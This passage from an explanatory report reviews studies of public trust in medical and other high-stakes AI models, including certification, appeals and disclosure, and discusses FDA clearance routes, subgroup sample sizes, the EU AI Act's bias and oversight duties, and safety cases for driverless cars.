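| The family doctor explains the results and makes the final judgement | 0.88 | 0.74 to 1.05 |

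An odds ratio of 1.48 would raise a 47% chance of choosing the AI clinic to about 57%. Proof that the AI was more accurate therefore helped, but many people still chose the doctor. In interviews with 24 patients before the main survey, most said they would see only an oncologist, even though the AI laboratory in the story was more accurate.

The assurance about racial bias had no clear effect, even though it also reminded participants that human doctors can be biased by stereotypes. The estimated odds ratio of 1.10 would raise a 47% chance of choosing the AI clinic to about 49%, and the top of the interval would raise it to about 54%. The assurance could therefore have a moderate benefit, but not one as large as the effect of proven accuracy. The estimate was highest among Hispanic respondents, at 1.49, but it was not statistically significant in any racial group. Black respondents were less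 likely than white respondents to choose the AI clinic (odds ratio 0.73), and the assurance did not clearly affect their choices.

No version of the story described the AI as biased, so this result is about reassurance rather than the discovery of bias. Participants were only told that the designers had removed the bias, and some may not have believed it or may never have worried about bias. Similarly, Angerschmid and colleagues found that reading that a system was fair did not significantly raise trust. Representative data did have an effect in the experiment by Bracic and colleagues, perhaps because people could compare two AIs side by side and the better dataset was an obvious reason to pick one.

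The severity of the illness made no detectable difference either. The story described leukaemia as potentially fatal and sleep apnoea as a problem of comfort and lifestyle. If higher stakes made people avoid models, participants should have chosen the specialist more often for leukaemia. This experiment was far larger than the two with German students, and its result is a reason to doubt that severity generally increases aversion to models.

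Robertson and colleagues were most surprised that the family doctor's promise to explain and weigh the results did not make people more likely to choose the AI clinic. This may be because the doctor made the same promise about results from either clinic, which gave people no particular reason to switch to the AI. The wording also left the specialist out of the AI's analysis, whereas Bracic's participants could have a clinician with them during the visit.

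### Doctors who use AI

Involving a human makes people more willing to accept AI, but they can be less willing to accept a human who uses it. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, Catherine Chen and Zhihan Cui gave 1,762 US adults one of four descriptions of an average doctor. Participants rated how likely they were to seek this doctor's help on a five-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

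| Description of the doctor | Average intention to seek help |
|---|---|
| Does not use AI at all | 0.63 |
| No mention of AI | 0.50 |
| Uses AI moderately | 0.34 |
| Uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

The fall from 0.63 to 0.30 is more than one step on the original scale. Most of it occurs between no AI use and moderate use, so people seem to have objected to the doctor using AI at all rather than to how much the doctor used it.

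The doctor who avoided AI may have done best because people assumed that any other doctor in 2024 might be using it, much as they might assume the worst about undisclosed training data. But the description of this doctor mentioned ChatGPT as an example, which may have made people worry about something they had not considered.

The example may also have exaggerated the aversion. ChatGPT was a general-purpose chatbot, not a medical device, and Chen and Cui suggest that patients may question the judgement of a doctor who relies on such a chatbot. The description also did not mention any benefit to the patient, such as a more accurate diagnosis. Participants who used AI more often were less put off by it.

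Patients respond differently when a study describes a specific medical tool. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a 2025 review, found that most cancer patients wanted doctors to use AI as an aid. In one study it covers, 83.4% of 199 patients preferred AI-assisted screening to screening by a doctor alone or an AI alone. Some patients would trust an AI alone if it was more accurate.

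### Appeals, audits and notices in companies

Companies that use models to hire people or pay insurance claims can offer safeguards to make those decisions more acceptable. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, tested several safeguards in nine surveys, each of 384 to 538 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. As in their study of government decisions from potholes to parole, they asked people to rate the legitimacy of decisions from −100 to 100. This time a company's program chose advertisements, songs, videos to remove, job applicants to hire or insurance claims to pay.

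The table shows how each safeguard changed the rating compared with only notifying people that a computer program had made the decision. The descriptions in one survey omitted the outcome of the decision, while those in another included whether it went for or against the person.

| Safeguard | Result of the decision not mentioned | Result of the decision mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a review board | +4.5 | +8.3 |
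| Yearly outside audit for bias | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| Professional who oversees the program | −6.5 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Impact assessment | −6.6 | −4.6 |

Only the appeal helped consistently. An impact assessment, in which the company itself examines the program's effects, did worse than a notice alone. Notices did not make decisions seem more legitimate in general either. Among descriptions that didn't mention results, those with a notice or another safeguard averaged 18.6, compared with 25.5 for those with none. Mentioning a safeguard may have reminded people that something could go wrong.

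An appeal raised a decision's perceived legitimacy most when the result was bad. Decisions with a bad result had an average legitimacy rating of −4.1 without any safeguard and 17.9 with an appeal, while those with a good result averaged 33.2 and 35.8. Different people took part in the two surveys, so some of the difference between having an appeal and having no safeguard may reflect the participants rather than the appeal. Even with an appeal, people rated decisions with a bad result as less legitimate than those with a good result.

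An appeal made little difference when the program had partly used the person's race. When results were not mentioned, such decisions averaged −34.1 without an appeal and −31.9 with one, a difference that could be chance. Decisions that favoured the person also averaged −34.2 when race was used, compared with 33.2 when it was not. People evidently object to racial discrimination by a model even when it benefits the person being judged.

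People may have objected to the use of race partly because it seemed irrelevant, not only because it was discriminatory. In some descriptions, the program had partly used the day of the week. Compared with using someone's online activity, this lowered perceived legitimacy by 23 to 35 points in the surveys that tested it, while using race lowered it by 40 to 47. An arbitrary factor unconnected to any group therefore caused more than half as large a drop as race did. The descriptions also made the use of race explicit. Patients of the health-care program that underestimated Black patients' needs would have had no such warning, because that program did not use race.

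The weak results for human oversight appear to conflict with Martin and Waldman's work on government decisions, in which a professional overseer made a program's parole decisions seem much more legitimate. But the overseer made little difference for decisions about potholes. Two of the five company decisions were about songs and advertisements, for which an overseer may seem just as unnecessary. None of the five put anyone's life at risk, so they don't show that hospital patients would be indifferent to human oversight.

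### The safeguards people say they want

Notices did little to increase legitimacy in these experiments, but most people want them. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. In the survey, 72% considered it extremely or very important for a health-care provider to tell them about any use of AI in their care. When asked about specific uses, 81% wanted to know if AI was used for diagnosis and 56% if it was used for scheduling an appointment. White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to know about AI in diagnosis, so demand for disclosure was not strongest among the groups that medical bias has most often harmed.

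King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,093 British adults, 76% of whom wanted officials to approve and regulate AI tools for patient care, even if this slowed their adoption. For each of four uses of AI, between 58% and 63% wanted advance notice and the right to opt out. Regulators already require some of these measures, although British hospitals do not have to offer an opt-out from AI that helps clinicians with direct care.

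The wishes and the experimental results agree on some safeguards and not on others.

| Safeguard | Support in surveys | Effect in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Telling patients about AI | 81% want to know if AI makes a diagnosis | Intention to see a doctor fell from 0.50 to 0.34 or less when the description mentioned AI |
| Official approval | 76% want it even if it slows adoption | 11.1 points more likely to choose the visit |
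| Human involvement | 55% want a second doctor to review the case if an AI disagrees with theirs | 18.4 points more likely to choose a visit with a clinician |

People can want to know whether their doctor uses AI and still trust the doctor less when they find out. Those who dislike it have a good reason to want to know, because only then can they object or go elsewhere. A hospital that tells patients about its use of AI may therefore respect their wishes and lose some of their trust.

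Surveys are also worse than experiments at measuring how much people would give up for a safeguard. The British question on approval mentioned slower adoption as a drawback, but the Pew questions on disclosure mentioned none. In the rash experiment, FDA approval of the AI raised the chance that people chose a visit by 11.1 points, so when only one of the two visits had an approved AI, people still chose the other about 39% of the time. Accuracy or the presence of a clinician often outweighed approval.

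People were especially reluctant to let an AI overrule a doctor. If an AI approved by the National Health Service disagreed with their doctor, only 7% of the British respondents would want to follow the AI because of evidence that it was more accurate in such cases, while 26% would want their own doctor to decide. This is compatible with accuracy being important in the experiments, because people can prefer the more accurate of two AIs and still want a person to make the decision.

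Bias was not prominent among the British respondents' concerns. When asked how they felt about AI in clinical tasks, 39% chose anxiety about its safety and accuracy and 24% chose concern that care would feel less human, but bias was not one of the options. When asked separately whether AI would change how fairly health-care providers treat people of all ethnicities, more people expected an improvement (35%) than a decline (16%), although 28% of those aged 18 to 24 expected a decline.

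### Whether hypothetical choices predict real ones

The participants in these experiments were making hypothetical choices, and none of them had a rash, a suspected leukaemia or a scan to read. Zhang and colleagues note that none of the experiments they reviewed compared people's answers with their actual behaviour. They also cite research in which choice experiments of this kind correctly predicted more than 93% of real choices. That figure does not come from studies of medical AI, and how impressive it is depends on how evenly people's choices were split. If 90% of people attend a screening appointment, for example, predicting that everyone will attend is correct 90% of the time.

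From their participants' answers, Pearce and colleagues calculated that introducing AI into breast screening in a way that conflicted with women's preferences could reduce participation by up to 22%. Yet they report that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in breast screening. The trials are only a partial test of the estimate, because they may have used arrangements that women found more acceptable than the worst in the survey, and women who strongly object to AI may not have joined. People's answers can also be unstable. When the survey repeated one of its questions, 26% of participants gave a different answer.

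In the King's College London survey, 54% of the 171 people who said a health-care professional had used a chatbot in their consultation were comfortable with it. Among everyone else, only 24% thought they would be. Experience of AI may change people's opinions, or people who are already comfortable with it may be more likely to notice and remember its use. As with people who had ridden in a driverless car, the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

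Robertson and colleagues suspect that a family doctor's recommendation would influence patients more in a real clinic than it did in the scenarios. Nearly all the patients they interviewed said they would rely heavily on their doctor in deciding whether to use AI. A patient who is ill, frightened and used to following their doctor's advice may never weigh up the AI's accuracy, certificates and training data.

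Most patients do not get to choose whether AI is used in their care. In the Pew survey, 46% of respondents did not know whether a health-care provider had ever used it, and 53% felt they had little or no say in the matter. The experiments therefore measure what patients would accept if they knew about the AI and had an alternative, and are a poorer guide to how often hospitals will use it.

### Safeguards that raise trust without improving the model

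Bracic and colleagues varied approval and certification independently of the AI's performance. A Mayo Clinic certificate raised acceptance of an AI described as equal to a specialist by about 11 points, although it did not make the AI any more accurate. The increase may still be reasonable, because patients cannot check a claim about performance and may find it more believable with a certificate from a respected institution. But people gave the least weight to certification by the local hospital, the only one of the three endorsements that could show whether the AI works on that hospital's patients.

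Whether a certificate justifies more trust depends on how many bad models fail to get one:

share of certified models that are good = good models that pass / all models that pass

Suppose that 60 of 100 models are accurate and fair, and 40 are not.

| | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Share of certified models that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict certifier | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| Certifier that passes everything | 60 | 40 | 60% |

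A patient who sees a certificate from the strict certifier has good reason to trust the model more. A certificate from the other certifier shouldn't affect the patient's trust, since 60% of the models were good before certification. If the patient knows neither certifier's record, either certificate may raise trust by the same amount.

The other safeguards can also mislead. A clinician's presence made people more willing to accept an AI diagnosis, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment became less accurate when they worked with a biased model. Representative data do not guarantee fair results either. The health-care program that predicted costs instead of illness would have been biased even if its data had been perfectly representative.

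An appeal can correct a model's mistakes without changing the model, if the reviewers are willing to overturn them. Martin and Waldman's participants read only that an appeal was possible, so a company could gain the same legitimacy from a review board that rejects every case, at least until enough people had appealed.

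## What regulators require before a high-stakes model is used

Official approval makes people more willing to accept a medical AI, but whether it should depends on what the regulator checked. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union generally requires a medical model to work equally well for every group of patients. The US regulator recommends evidence of how a model performs across groups, and requires representative test data for some kinds of device. The EU has passed a law with explicit duties on bias, but they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

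### How the FDA clears medical AI

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. A manufacturer usually takes one of three routes to market.

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to it |
| De Novo | The device is of a new type, with low or moderate risk | Rules for that type can keep it reasonably safe and effective |
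| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | Scientific evidence that this device is safe and effective |

Most AI medical devices have taken the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an earlier one. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the earlier device need not use AI. Among other conditions, the new device must have the same intended use and must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. This comparison does not by itself establish that either device works equally well for all patients.

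Once the FDA has accepted a new type of device through De Novo, other companies can use that device as the comparison for their own 510(k) submissions (PolicyRisk, *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools*). In June 2026 the FDA published such a classification for machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical images (FDA, 2026). It has also moved some products from class III to class II, including software that detects and diagnoses disease in scans (Carey, *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*). FDA orders now put devices that help doctors detect melanoma in class II as well.

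The FDA can still require demanding tests for a class II device through "special controls", which are binding requirements for one type of device. For the radiology software, PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* lists tests of the software alone and of doctors using it, with representative test data. The tests use measures such as sensitivity (the share of sick people the software finds) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears).

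The FDA's draft guidance addresses bias more directly, recommending that manufacturers collect evidence on whether a device benefits people of different races, ethnicities, sexes and ages similarly. Manufacturers do not have to follow this recommendation and may take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA has made finalising the guidance a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), but the final version will not be binding either.

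Models can also change after clearance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A test result for a particular group of patients may therefore come from an earlier version of the model, unless the plan includes repeating that test. The rules for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking for views on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

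### How often group results are public

Reviews of the FDA's public documents have found few results for separate demographic groups. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Eric Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2015 and 2020. Only 17 of the device studies reported that the manufacturer had considered performance in demographic subgroups.

A later and larger review, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), covered 692 devices. Only 3.6% of the devices' documents reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their ages. Without these facts, a hospital cannot tell whether a device was tested on patients like its own.

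These figures cover only what was published. A manufacturer may have given the FDA results by patient group that the public summary omits, so the reviews do not prove that the agency cleared the devices without seeing such results. They do show that doctors and patients mostly could not check whether a device was fair and had to trust the FDA and the manufacturer.

### How many patients a group result needs

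The results may be missing partly because of the cost of testing. Suppose a model finds 90% of sick people in most groups but only 80% in a group that makes up 5% of cases. Its overall sensitivity is 89.5%, almost the same as 90%. To notice the problem, the manufacturer has to test enough sick people from the smaller group.

The number depends on several assumptions. Here the manufacturer already knows the 90% figure precisely from the larger group, and a reliable diagnosis establishes who is sick. The patients are a random sample of sick people in their group. The manufacturer accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and a 20% chance of missing a real drop to 80%. The standard approximation is then

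n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 86

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the accepted 5% and 20% risks. All 86 people tested must have the disease and belong to the group, so a manufacturer that recruits patients as they arrive must recruit far more than 86.

| | Drop affects everyone | Drop affects only the 5% group |
|---|---|---|
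| Sick people needed | 86 | 1,720 (86 from the group) |
| People to examine if 1 in 100 is sick | 8,600 | 172,000 |

Finding the drop in the smaller group takes 20 times as many people, because only one sick person in 20 belongs to it. Detecting a smaller drop takes even more. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the manufacturer would need 316 sick people from the group, or 6,320 sick people from the whole population.

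Manufacturers can reduce the cost by recruiting from the group directly or by searching archives for scans of patients known to have had the disease. But an archive may not record ethnicity, and old scans may differ from the ones the model will be used on.

In Wu and colleagues' review, the median sample size was about 300 patients among devices whose documents gave one. If all 300 were sick and 5% belonged to a particular group, the test would include 15 members of that group. A model that found 12 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 93%, which is compatible with both serious bias and none. A data set can therefore represent the population accurately and still be too small to show whether the model is fair, and a manufacturer may find "no significant difference between groups" only because it tested too few people.

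### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places its main duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing job applicants, borrowers or people who claim public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are, or are part of, products that are covered by the safety laws in Annex I and need an outside assessment. Many medical models are in this second group.

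*Article 10* requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also consider the setting in which people will use the system, since data from one country or hospital may not suit another.

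The article also covers assumptions about what the data measure. This would have been relevant to the US health-care program that used the cost of care to represent patients' need for it, because a provider that seriously examined that assumption would have had to ask whether equal spending meant equal need.

Checking a model for bias can require information that EU law otherwise protects. A provider cannot compare error rates by ethnicity without knowing or estimating patients' ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the Act in July 2026, which lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them when the bias has been corrected or the retention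 period ends, whichever comes first.

The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. A hospital could use it to check a purchased model on its own patients. But the new article does not require these organisations to look for bias.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. *Article 13* requires the instructions to include performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". A provider could argue that group figures are inappropriate because its samples were too small for reliable estimates, although an assessor might answer that it should have collected more data. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, and neither article requires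 the hospital to pass the figures on to patients.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems so that human overseers can understand each system's limits, interpret its output, and overrule or stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Checking that people will press a system's stop button at the right time is much harder than checking that the button exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. In the experiments with biased advice, people who were free to overrule a model still followed many of its mistakes, and warnings only partly helped. A realistic test would therefore give overseers some cases in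 which the model is wrong and count how many they correct, separately for each group of patients.

### When the EU duties apply

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them by more than a year for Annex III uses and by a year for products.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
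| Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, technical documents that translate the Act's general wording into specific requirements. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Without these standards, a provider has little official help in deciding what counts as "sufficiently representative" data.

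Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment mainly delayed them instead of fixing them. Someone worried about biased models could object instead that the delay leaves people without the Act's protections for longer.

The postponement also affects models sold in the meantime. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new duties, until it makes a significant change. A company that starts selling a diagnostic model to private clinics in July 2028 could therefore sell the same model in 2029 without examining its data for bias as the Act requires. It would still have to comply with existing EU medical device law.

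Who checks compliance depends on the system. For a medical device that already needs an outside assessment, the assessor will check the AI requirements too. But the Commission may exempt products from some of the Act's duties where existing product law gives equal protection, and it must specify these cases by August 2027. Among Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can currently require outside assessment, so the provider of a hiring model will assess its own compliance.

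### How engineers argue that a driverless car is safe

The Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The EU intends to write corresponding requirements into those laws. Meanwhile, driverless-car engineers have developed ways to justify using a component that learned from examples and will sometimes fail.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in the United States in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument in which each claim about safety rests on narrower claims, and those rest on evidence. Developers must justify their own safety targets, have someone independent assess the argument, and watch for signs after launch that the argument was wrong. The standard does not prescribe a particular technology or a maximum crash rate.

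An engineer might break down the claim that a car will avoid pedestrians at night like this:

1. The camera's model detects nearly all pedestrians early enough to stop.
2. A second sensor detects most of those the camera misses.
3. The car slows down when neither sensor can see well.
4. The company records near misses and withdraws the car if they exceed a stated rate.

The second claim allows for an imperfect model. Suppose the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and so does a radar. If their failures are independent, both miss only one pedestrian in a million:

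1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If heavy rain or another shared cause makes the radar miss one in ten of the pedestrians the camera misses, both sensors miss one pedestrian in 10,000. That is 100 times as many as they would both miss if the sensors failed independently. The safety case therefore needs evidence about failures that occur together, as well as each sensor's error rate.

Road tests alone could not easily replace this argument. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its cars are no worse:

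miles needed = −ln(0.05) / (1 / 100,000,000) ≈ 300,000,000

This assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same. A company that waited for such evidence before launch could not sell the car for years, and might have to start again after a major software update. A safety case lets the company combine simulations, tests of individual parts and road tests. Its conclusion can be wrong if the engineers overlooked a hazard, so the safety case also includes monitoring after launch.

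### Legal requirements and public expectations

The public's stated limits are stricter than the legal ones. In several surveys, people wanted a model to make fewer errors than humans do, while the FDA may clear a device because it is equivalent to an earlier one, and the AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy. Regulators are not necessarily too lenient, because a model no better than a specialist could still help patients who would otherwise wait months to see one. Most of the survey questions did not mention this benefit.

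The law matches public preferences more closely on human involvement. Many people want a doctor present or in charge, and the AI Act requires effective human oversight. But a patient reassured by a doctor may assume that the doctor will catch the model's mistakes, which is the hardest part of oversight to prove.

The EU's requirements on bias go further than anything people asked for in the surveys, where few researchers raised the subject. They would have addressed several faults in the Dutch childcare-benefit model. The tax authority would have had to examine its data for discrimination, and officials would have had to receive enough information to interpret the score instead of seeing only a number. Whether this would have protected the parents depends on how honestly the authority assessed itself, since a benefits model is an Annex III use with no outside assessor. The requirements would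 not have changed the harsh rules behind many of the accusations.

Compliance could make a model more deserving of trust without making patients trust it more. If a hospital corrects a bias its patients never knew about, they have better reason to trust the model but no new information. An FDA approval can also raise trust more than the evidence justifies, since patients might respond the same way to an approval based on 15 people from their group as to one based on 86.

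Publishing group results would connect the two more closely, but members of a group that the model works less well for would rightly trust it less, and might ask for a second test. A regulator that judged publication by average trust might consider it a failure, even though it could save some of these people's lives.
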